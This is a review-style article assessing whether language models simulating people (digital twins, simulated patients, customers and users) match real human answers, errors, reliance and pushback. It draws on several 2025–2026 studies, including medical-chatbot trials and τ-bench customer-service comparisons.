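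Other studies of digital twins have reported much better figures. Anthis and colleagues give most prominence to a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for up to two hours and put each transcript into a prompt. The resulting agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. That is a sensible benchmark, because a simulation can't be expected to match people better than they match themselves. But the figure measures accuracy, which, as the table shows, can be high even for a model with no information about the individuals. Park and colleagues also found a correlation much higher than 0.2. Peng and colleagues say the difference arises because Park's team correlated each person's answers across questions, while their own team correlated the answers to each question across people.

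In the hospital example, suppose that all nurses readily accept the tool's advice on sprained ankles and seldom accept it on chest pain. A simulated nurse that follows this pattern will give answers that correlate well with every real nurse's answers across the cases, even if the simulation contains no information about which nurses are careful. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation on the tasks where that was possible. The first kind was medium to large, and the second was mostly below 0.3.

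### Too little spread, even with the right average

Simulated answers also vary too little in studies that don't use digital twins. Earlier work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, which Peng and colleagues cite, found that models told to answer as members of a demographic group gave answers that were too uniform and that stereotyped the group.

A simulation can match the average human answer and still miss much of the variation among people. Wu and colleagues describe a game in which each player names a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Human and GPT-4 choices both clustered at 33, 50 and 66, but people also chose many numbers in between, which GPT-4 chose far less often. A researcher who looked only at the peaks would miss this difference and judge the simulation a success.

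In Wu and colleagues' review, all 14 studies that compared simulations with human data checked the average, but only nine checked the variation. If the average is right but the variation is too small, Wu and colleagues would still accept qualitative conclusions about a group, such as that opinions split into camps, but not exact proportions or accounts of any single agent. If the average is also wrong, they think researchers can learn little about real people from the simulation.

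The first case is riskier for a safety team than for a social scientist, because an accident can depend on a single unusual person, such as the one operator in a hundred who is careless.

### Security and privacy behaviour

Few laboratory comparisons concern safety directly. The closest is *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether simulated users could serve as crash-test dummies for new products. The researchers turned 15 published studies of real people into 30 tests. Four compare attitudes, such as how worried people are about data collection. Eleven compare behaviour, such as whether people reveal more on a casual-looking website than on an official-looking one. The other 15 check whether the simulated answers correlate as people's do, with those who worry more also seeing more risk.

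Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100. The scores need care, however, because the formula for behaviour does not measure closeness to the human result. It takes the ratio r between how common a behaviour is in one condition and how common it is in the other, and for effects in the right direction it gives

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

up to a maximum of 100. The human ratio does not appear in it. Suppose that real people disclose a secret 1.4 times as often on the casual site. A simulation that reproduced this perfectly would score 54, and one in which they disclosed it 63 times as often would score 95. A high behaviour score can therefore mean that the simulation greatly exaggerates a human effect, and a score in the fifties can be a perfect match. What the formula does pick up is an effect in the wrong direction, which scores below 50. That happened in some set-ups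 for a finding known as the control paradox: people who get more control over what is published reveal more sensitive information, and some simulated users revealed less.

The attitude scores are sounder than the behaviour scores because they measure the distance between simulated and human averages. Prompts with only demographic facts scored about 66, which corresponds to a gap of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest OpenAI model of its generation, had the highest attitude score, at 79. Smaller models also often beat larger ones across all 30 tests, and extra reasoning did not help, but those totals include the doubtful behaviour scores.

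Describing a simulated person's attitude to the topic being measured can remove nearly all variation from the answers. Researchers asked 759 simulated people how often they shred or burn personal documents, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the personas described a general outlook on security and privacy, 461 answered 5, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the personas described an attitude to the topic of the questionnaire, 754 answered 5, and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. A safety team that wrote "you are careful about checking AI advice" into its simulated nurses' personas could expect similarly little variation.

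### Errors that look human

Simulated people can also make different kinds of errors from real people. Keramati, Cao and colleagues, in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models to write faulty solutions to 37 beginners' Java exercises and compared them with about 74,000 different faulty programs by real students. All the programs ran but gave wrong results, so the errors were in logic rather than syntax.

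Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing their origin. They attributed 164 of the 196 model-written programs (84%) to students. This result is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many of the 205 real programs they attributed to students, and a judge who attributed every program to students would score 100%. The plausibility ratings are more informative because they cover both groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, the synthetic errors were rated more plausible as students' errors than the real ones, with averages of 4.27 and 3.78.

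The reason becomes clear from a count of the types of error.

| Type of error | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition (such as "and" for "or") | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary (such as stopping one item too early) | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task or method of solution | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Endless loop, variable scope or data type | 10.8% | 1.0% |
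| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The models made textbook errors, each clear and self-contained. Students made many such errors too, but over a quarter of their programs were muddled in ways that fitted no single category. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, which told the models to make exactly one logical error in each program. Because of these instructions, the study also provides no evidence of how often a simulated student would make errors unprompted.

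Synthetic errors can therefore look human individually but occur in different proportions from human errors, and a safety estimate needs the proportions to match. Suppose that a checking program catches every wrong condition and every boundary error but nothing else. It would catch 68% of the errors in the synthetic programs but 37% of those in the students' programs, even though an expert who read the synthetic errors one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

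The table gives results for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, after several rounds of criticism and revision. To compare all five models, Keramati and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn the structure of each synthetic program into that of the most similar student program. The average was 16 changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 81 and 101 for GPT-5, depending on the prompt. The match was also worse on the exercises that students found hardest, where a teacher or safety team would most want to know what people get wrong.

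### Where the distortions come from

Researchers have proposed several causes for the differences between simulated and human answers, but have tested only some of them. Aher and colleagues suggested that hyper-accuracy comes from training models to be truthful and helpful. The older models in their study had less of this training and were less accurate, but they were also generally less capable, so the comparison can't show which difference lowered their accuracy. Anthis and colleagues suspect that training models to give pleasing answers also makes simulated people too trusting and agreeable, but note that none of the studies they reviewed had examined this explicitly.

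Ge and colleagues came closest to a proper test by comparing pairs of open models that shared an origin but differed in their later training. The version with mathematical training was consistently the one that chose like a calculator. They also compared models between stages of training and found that the stage that trains a model towards answers people prefer had no systematic effect. This counts against the idea that agreeable training is the main cause, at least for choices between gambles. The effect of such training on a simulated person's factual knowledge remains untested.

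Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of spread in models' answers to the basic training on text. They argue, from theory and without testing it, that a model learning to predict the next word earns more reward for common expressions than for rare ones, so its answers drift towards the mainstream. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a perfect predictor would give every continuation its true probability, including the rare ones. Some of the variety is probably lost later, when developers train the model towards the answers users prefer.

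The way that text describes groups may add to the problem. A prompt that says "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" can lead a model to draw on text about such men as well as text by them. Anthis and colleagues add that later training may reward a model for assuming that the person is the most typical member of the group. A shortage of information about the individual does not seem to be the only problem, because giving digital twins 500 personal answers slightly improved how well they ranked people but left the spread too small.

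Finally, a model may have memorised the result of a famous experiment. Peng and colleagues examined the *default effect*, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published version of the experiment but not in a new version. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison does not cleanly test memorisation. In other studies, though, the twins also gave the result the literature predicted whenever that prediction was clear. A triage tool's recommendation works much like a default, since the nurse can accept it or change it. A safety team that checked its simulated nurses only against published experiments could easily overestimate how closely they match real nurses.

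### A promising method or a category mistake?

The most favourable evidence concerns how changes in experimental conditions affect people's answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 70 experiments on Americans mentioned earlier. According to Anthis and colleagues, the model predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. The experiments were preregistered and the prompts were simple. On this evidence, a model can often forecast which of several messages or designs will change people's answers most.

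A figure of this kind measures whether the predicted effects rise and fall with the real ones, and it would stay the same if every prediction were doubled. Overestimation is a realistic concern, because Peng and colleagues cite other research which found that models overestimate the effects of experiments. The result gives a hospital some reason to trust a model's prediction of which of two screens makes nurses check more carefully, but not its prediction of how many more errors they would catch. The result concerns averages over many people, so it does not conflict with the weak correlations for individuals.

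Anthis and colleagues conclude that the obstacles are tractable and that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. They expect richer prompts and training on social science data to make simulations useful for more purposes. They cite Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues trained on data from 160 psychological experiments, as an example of such training. Centaur predicted human choices better than existing psychological models did.

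Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They argue that a model learns from the wording of its training text, so it can be expected to respond like people only to wording that resembles that text. But experiments are worth running because they test something new, and their wording then no longer resembles the training text.

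To test this, they took 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study in which a model had matched human ratings almost perfectly, and altered a word or two in each to change its meaning. One scenario describes a man who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and the new version reads "to shave him". A final sample of 374 Americans rated the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4. When "shame" became "shave", the average human rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.8. The correlations between human ratings and those of four models fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones. Centaur did no better than the ordinary model from which Binz and colleagues had built it.

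All four models were old or small even by the standards of 2025, and current ones would probably distinguish "shaving" from "shaming". The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what models can do today. Work on the default effect gives the underlying objection better support, because much newer twins reproduced the known result in the textbook experiment but not in a new one. Other simulations did carry over to new material, which counts against the objection. For instance, Aher and colleagues wrote their own sentences and their own variant of Milgram's experiment to guard against memorisation, and the best model still reproduced the human pattern with the new sentences.

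Schröder and colleagues also relay the argument that since a simulation might fail in any new setting, researchers have to check it against human data there, and once they have that data they no longer need the simulation. This is persuasive for a single experiment, but less so for a hospital that revises its tool every month. The hospital could compare simulated and real nurses once and then run many variations, provided that they stay close to what it has checked. Both camps recognise that the main difficulty is deciding how close is close enough. Anthis and colleagues list generalisation to new contexts among their five unsolved problems and regard it as necessary before the method can spread.

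In practice, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schröder and colleagues also approve of using language models for brainstorming, pilot testing and refining experimental materials. They object to using simulated answers as the primary data, and they want researchers to validate a model against people again for every new application. By that standard, the hospital would test real nurses on its own tool before it showed the board any figure from the simulation.

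## Whether simulated users predict how people fare with AI assistants

Several research teams have run tests of this kind with members of the public instead of nurses. They gave real and simulated users the same task and AI assistant, then compared how often each group succeeded. Success depends on the whole conversation, including what the user tells the assistant, how the assistant interprets it and whether the user acts on the reply. A simulated user that answers questionnaires much as people do could still succeed or fail at different points in the conversation than people do.

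### Real and simulated patients in a medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

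Each of the 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, worked through one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each participant chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' lists counted as correct.

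Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patients. They ran 300 of these simulated conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
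| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the models did alone, while real people did so at least 12 percentage points less often. The simulation reproduced only part of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions. Compared with the models alone, accuracy fell by 34 points when simulated patients consulted the models about a scenario, and by more than 60 points when real people did.

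The simulation also had no equivalent of the control group, so a safety team with only the simulated results could not have discovered the trial's most important result. People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people without one, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

### Where people lost the right answer

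Models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, in conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to the model's questions.

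The rest of the loss came after the model replied. At least three in ten conversations contained a relevant condition that the participant left out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models made errors too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room.

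The prompt for the simulated patients told GPT-4o to use lay language and keep its messages short, and it threatened a penalty for inventing symptoms. Nothing in it would lead the patient to forget a symptom, think it irrelevant or disregard a good suggestion. The prompt also included the sentence "You do not have any medical knowledge", but this does not remove what GPT-4o knows, and the model named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it answered alone. Hyper-accuracy is therefore a likely reason for the simulated patients' better results, although the trial did not test this.

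### Always right or always wrong

In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten conversations or in none. Some of these results could be due to chance, since a patient who is right 75% of the time will occasionally be right ten times in a row. But if success rates had been spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only five or six combinations would have come out all-or-nothing. The simulated patients were therefore close to the extreme in which everyone errs on the same cases.

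To see whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's score on each scenario from the simulated score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people do too. For choosing the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. All-or-nothing simulated scores flatten the line because human scores vary less. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so people did no better on the scenarios where simulated patients did well.

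Each slope is estimated from only ten scenarios and has a margin of error between 0.25 and 0.51. Some of the relationships could therefore be moderate, but a slope of 1 is outside the margin in all six cases. A hospital that used such a simulation to find which symptoms its patients most need help with could easily choose the wrong ones.

The trial has other limits. Its models date from 2024, and one model with one prompt played every simulated patient. The researchers preregistered the human experiment but added the simulation afterwards to help explain the results. The human participants were imagining an illness, without the fear or pain that might change what a real patient says. The result shows that one reasonable and widely copied way of simulating patients failed, but a different prompt or a newer model might do better.

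### Customer service with users from four countries

Tests with newer models come mostly from customer service, where developers routinely use simulated users. In τ-bench, a common set of test tasks, a language model normally plays the user and has a written goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with louder keys. The *agent*, another language model that can look up and change orders, has to achieve this goal within the shop's rules. A conversation counts as a success if the agent gives all the required information and leaves the shop's database in the one expected state.

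In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that simulated the user. On 115 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore raise an agent's measured success rate by about nine points by changing only the simulated user. Part of the difference may be chance, since each figure is an average of three runs that varied by more than three points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the tasks in training.

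The researchers then recruited people to play the user. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Adults aged 18 to 34 from India, Kenya and Nigeria also took part. Most groups had about 40 members, and each person attempted four of 18 tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. To get a balanced set, they then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average on the 18 tasks was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

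### The calibration error

Two averages can be close even when the results for particular tasks are far apart, so Seshadri and colleagues also calculated a *calibration error*. They adapted it from a measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of w × |h − s|

Here h is the success rate with people at one level of difficulty, s is the rate with simulated users at that level, and w is the share of the human conversations at that level. Gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. A simulation that is 20 points too low on the harder half of the tasks and 20 points too high on the easier half has the correct average success rate but a calibration error of 20 points.

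The error was 15.1 points for all American participants together. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time.

| American participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
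| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The agent succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated users and 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English. With AAVE speakers, it succeeded only 39.4% of the time. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest, at 19 percentage points, among people aged 55 and over, but only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

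A shop that tested its agent only on the simulated users would get a fairly accurate estimate for one group of customers but would not see that the agent served another group worse. This failure of spread fidelity matters in practice because the system fails most often for the people the simulation leaves out.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones and judged who was responsible for each failure.

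| Failed conversations with | Agent responsible | User responsible | Both responsible | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Real users | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

Agents left out required information or got it wrong in 31.4% of simulated conversations, but in only 12% to 24% of human ones, depending on the group. They took unnecessary actions, such as changing something the task didn't call for, less often with simulated users than with any human group. A developer working from the simulated failures would spend most of their effort on the agent's own mistakes, but the failures with real users suggest giving priority to helping the agent cope with people who misread the task or follow only part of it.

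### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Some of the calibration error probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to supply the simulated success rates. A task can land in the 0% group because it is impossible for the simulated user or because five runs happened to go badly. Success rates that were low by chance tend to rise when the tasks are run again, and those that were high by chance tend to fall, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

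A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For a task that succeeded k times in five runs, the expected success rate in new runs is then

(k + 1) / 7

If the same simulated user tried the tasks again, it would succeed on about 14% of those in the 0% group and 86% of those in the 100% group. Chance could therefore account for nearly half of the 31-point gap on the hardest tasks. At the 60% level, however, the expected success rate on a new attempt is 57%, so chance explains only about three of the 21 points by which the simulation overestimated success.

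The effect averages about nine points over the six levels. In this design, even simulated users that behaved exactly like people would be expected to have a calibration error of nine points or more. That is not far below the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, but well below the 20.3 for AAVE speakers. The effect would be smaller if most tasks were nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail.

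Another of the researchers' results suggests that the difficulty levels were unstable. When they told the simulated user to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if success rates are evenly spread, we would expect about 11 tasks to move even with the same prompt.

### A larger test with 31 simulators

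Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, sorted their tasks in a way that largely avoids this problem. They had 451 people in the United States play the user in all 165 shopping and airline tasks of τ-bench, three times per task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 models play the user in the same tasks. They measured each task's difficulty by its average success rate across all the simulators, so chance failures with any one simulator hardly affected it.

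The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with users simulated by most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated users that volunteer all the relevant details at the start and cooperate when the agent makes errors.

Their calibration errors were mostly much lower than 15 points. When GPT-4o played the user, the error was 9.6 points. The three groups of people who did the same tasks differed from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure, so on this test GPT-4o was not much further from people than people were from each other. The drop from 15.1 to 9.6 is consistent with the selection of tasks having raised the earlier figure, but it doesn't prove this, because the agent, the participants and the number of difficulty levels also differed.

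The comparison may also make people look better than they are. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check the human transcripts and kept only those that passed. The model checked, among other things, whether participants had made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions and had not made up facts. In a trial on 51 transcripts, it rejected 15, including six that one of the researchers would have kept. Online studies need some protection against participants who don't try, but real customers can also be careless or confused, so excluding such people removes some of the human errors being studied.

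This filter may help explain why two analyses differ so much in the share of failures they attribute to users. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, analysed 483 of the human conversations from this study and attributed 21% of the failures to the user, compared with 62% in the analysis by Seshadri and colleagues. The two teams also used different methods to assign responsibility, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often users cause failures in general.

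The definition of success is also uncertain. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues said that the agent had completed their task in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check scored as failures. Some of them were probably right, because the check accepts only one final state of the database and a task may have other good solutions. Others may have believed that the agent had issued a refund or booked a new flight when it had not. For a safety team, those are undetected errors, and comparing success rates does not show whether simulated users would have missed them too.

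### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

In both customer-service studies, the average success rate was higher with simulated users than with real people. It was 50% against 45% with American participants in the first study, and up to 78% against 64% in the second. The second study also reported that simulated users deflate success on the hardest tasks, but that result comes from three tasks the researchers had chosen because the simulated user failed them every time.

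Regression to the mean explains part of that deflation, and homogeneity could explain some of the rest. If a simulated user misreads an instruction the same way on every run, the task scores 0%, even though some people will read it correctly. Some people will also make mistakes on tasks that the simulated user always handles well. A simulation with too little variation is therefore too pessimistic about the hardest tasks and too optimistic about the easiest ones, even if its average is right. Rerunning the chosen tasks with the same simulated user would separate the two explanations, because a score would stay at 0% if homogeneity caused it and rise if chance did.

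The direction of the average error also depends on the simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller tested three models as users without any special persona. The agent succeeded 61% of the time with people, 70% with GPT 5.4 Mini, and 40% with either Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A success rate with simulated users is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the rate with people.

A simulated user can produce a low success rate without reproducing the difficulties people have. Four of the 31 models in Zhou and colleagues' study were small models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, and all four produced lower success rates than human users did. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following instructions for a complex role. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Such a user makes the agent fail for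 reasons that would not arise with a real customer.

Even a simulator with a reasonable average may be poor at predicting which conversations will fail. Kantharuban and Mueller measured this with a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to successes and failures. GPT 5.4 Mini scored 0.56, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing with the same overall success rate. The best of the methods they tested, including their own, scored 0.62. Two people attempting the same task often get different results, so perfect agreement isn't realistic. But when two people's results differed, the results of their simulated counterparts also differed in only about a third of cases at best.

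### Do more capable models make better users?

To compare the 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four measures cover how the user talks, including the share of polite messages and how early the user gives details. The other two are the calibration error and how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

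The researchers compared these scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. More capable models clearly scored higher only in OpenAI's GPT series, where scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Stronger models have appeared since, but these results give no reason to expect them to simulate users better just because they are stronger.

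The index combines different measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people, yet its index was the second-lowest of the 27 general-purpose models because it talked so differently from human users. Calibration error is more relevant for a team that wants to predict failures. It fell from 33.9 points for GPT-3.5-turbo to 9.6 for GPT-4o, but rose to 17.2 for GPT-5.1.

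Kantharuban and Mueller also found that the simulators that sounded most human did not consistently reproduce people's results best. One method for generating personas produced users that a judge model found hard to distinguish from people. The agent succeeded 16% to 39% of the time with those users, depending on the underlying model, compared with 61% of the time with people.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately damaged simulated users in ten ways to test which measures would detect the faults. They told some users to approve broken work, for example, and gave others the wrong goal. The measures of conversational behaviour from the 31-simulator study did not reliably detect any of the ten faults. The team's own measures detected all ten, though the team had designed both the faults and the measures. A simulated user can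 therefore talk much like a person and still accept work that a real user would reject. A hospital studying its nurses' checks would most need a simulation to get this kind of behaviour right.

### Comparing one assistant with another

A developer often needs to know only which of several assistants is best. Neither customer-service study can show whether simulated users would rank assistants correctly, because each compared people with simulated users on only one assistant.

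*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. One was a standard model, one was further trained on many people's preferences, one was trained on the participant's own preferences, and one had a description of the participant in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated each participant from a profile the person had provided two years earlier.

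The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in broadly the same order as people did. They predicted a particular person's preferences much less accurately than that person's own earlier choices did. They also raised different topics from the real participants, varied far less, and were more influenced by a chatbot's position on the screen. The similar ranking is the most encouraging of these results, but it concerns which chatbot people liked. People in the same experiment rewarded flattery, so the chatbot they preferred was not necessarily the one that would lead them into the fewest errors.

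Rankings from simulated users do not always match rankings from people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) compares methods of working out a writer's preferred style, first with GPT-4o as the writer and then with people. The results differed greatly, partly because people settled for text that was good enough. The researchers suspect that their experimental design increased the difference.

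## Whether simulated users trust, doubt and tire as people do

A success rate depends on many small reactions during conversations with an AI system, including whether people accept an answer or look it up, object to it or let it pass, and carry on or give up. The hospital needs its nurses to doubt the triage tool when it is wrong, even with the last patient of a night shift. Several recent studies have compared these reactions in real and simulated people.

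### Accepting an answer

In the 2025 study Rel-A.I., Kaitlyn Zhou's team measured when people accept an answer they can't yet verify. Fifty people saw a question and the opening words of an AI agent's answer, which expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence. They then chose whether to use the agent's answer or look up the answer themselves. The 90 questions covered five subjects, so the study produced 15 reliance rates, one for each subject at each level of confidence.

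Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same questions to language models. In their main test, the agent's answer began "I'm certain it's", "I think it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and they recorded the probability the model assigned to relying on it. They averaged over both orders of the two options, because models often favour an option because of its position.

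| Subject and expressed confidence | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| College mathematics, moderate | 58.5% | 35.0% | 48.8% |
| College mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Law, moderate | 49.6% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Mistral Small came closest to people's reliance rates, with an average error of 22.5 percentage points. Most of this error comes from confidently worded answers. Averaged over the five subjects, people relied on 87% of these and 9% of weakly worded ones, while Mistral Small relied on 43% and 11%. Confident wording therefore increased the model's reliance too, but by 32 points instead of 77. A hospital that used such a simulation to choose the wording of its tool's advice could badly underestimate how much a confident tone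 discourages checking.

The researchers also compared subject areas at the same level of confidence. With strong wording, people relied on mathematics answers 6.8 points more often than on law answers, but for Qwen 72B the difference was 53 points. Mistral Small's average error on such differences was 8.3 points, whereas assuming that the subject area makes no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points.

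This test is hard because people's rates varied little between subjects. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would differ from the first by about 3.5 points by chance, and only eight of the 30 human differences are statistically clear. With an effect this small, a model can also get a low error without reproducing it. In another version of the test, a tiny model that looked up every answer had an error of 4.6 points, lower than the errors of the three models that sometimes relied on the agent. Confident wording has a much larger effect, so Mistral Small's failure to reproduce the size of that effect is more serious.

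Phi 3.5 mini, a small model, relied on the agent far too often. When the prompt gave it personas with different knowledge of trivia and different habits of checking, its error in the reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. A safety team that adjusted its personas until the overall acceptance rate looked right could therefore make its comparisons less reliable.

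Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models might do better. The human data also come from only one task, with little at stake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so nurses might behave quite differently from these 50 people.

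### Noticing that the advice is wrong

Rel-A.I. hid the answers, so it could not test whether people notice wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes *over-reliance*, which is accepting incorrect advice, from *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice. A simulation can match people's overall acceptance rate and still get the rates of both errors wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system's advice was correct in 75% of trials and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. This means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

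A simulated user who knew every answer could also override 30.5% of the advice, by rejecting all of the wrong advice and 7% of the correct advice. The overall rate would match that of real people, but the simulated user would catch every error, whereas people missed about six in ten.

People who have time to check an AI model's answers may still trust wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right. In one of their two experiments, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A simulation in which checking simply removes errors would not reproduce this effect.

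### Objecting to an answer

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied objections in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had expressed. A simulator received each conversation through that reply and wrote the user's next message. A judge model labelled a real or simulated message as *pushback* if the user disputed or doubted what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

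Among users who replied, real ones pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang subtracts one difference from the other to get the *stance gap*:

stance gap = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 points

A simulator that was more argumentative than people by the same amount in both situations would have a gap of zero. Luna's negative gap means it reacted less than people do to whether the assistant agreed with the user. It reacted much more to whether the assistant was right.

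| What the assistant did | Real users pushed back | Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect view | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In the last row, the simulator often argued against the person it was playing. One user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole when seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, writing as that user, explained why it fails. In a sample of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten, and no real user did.

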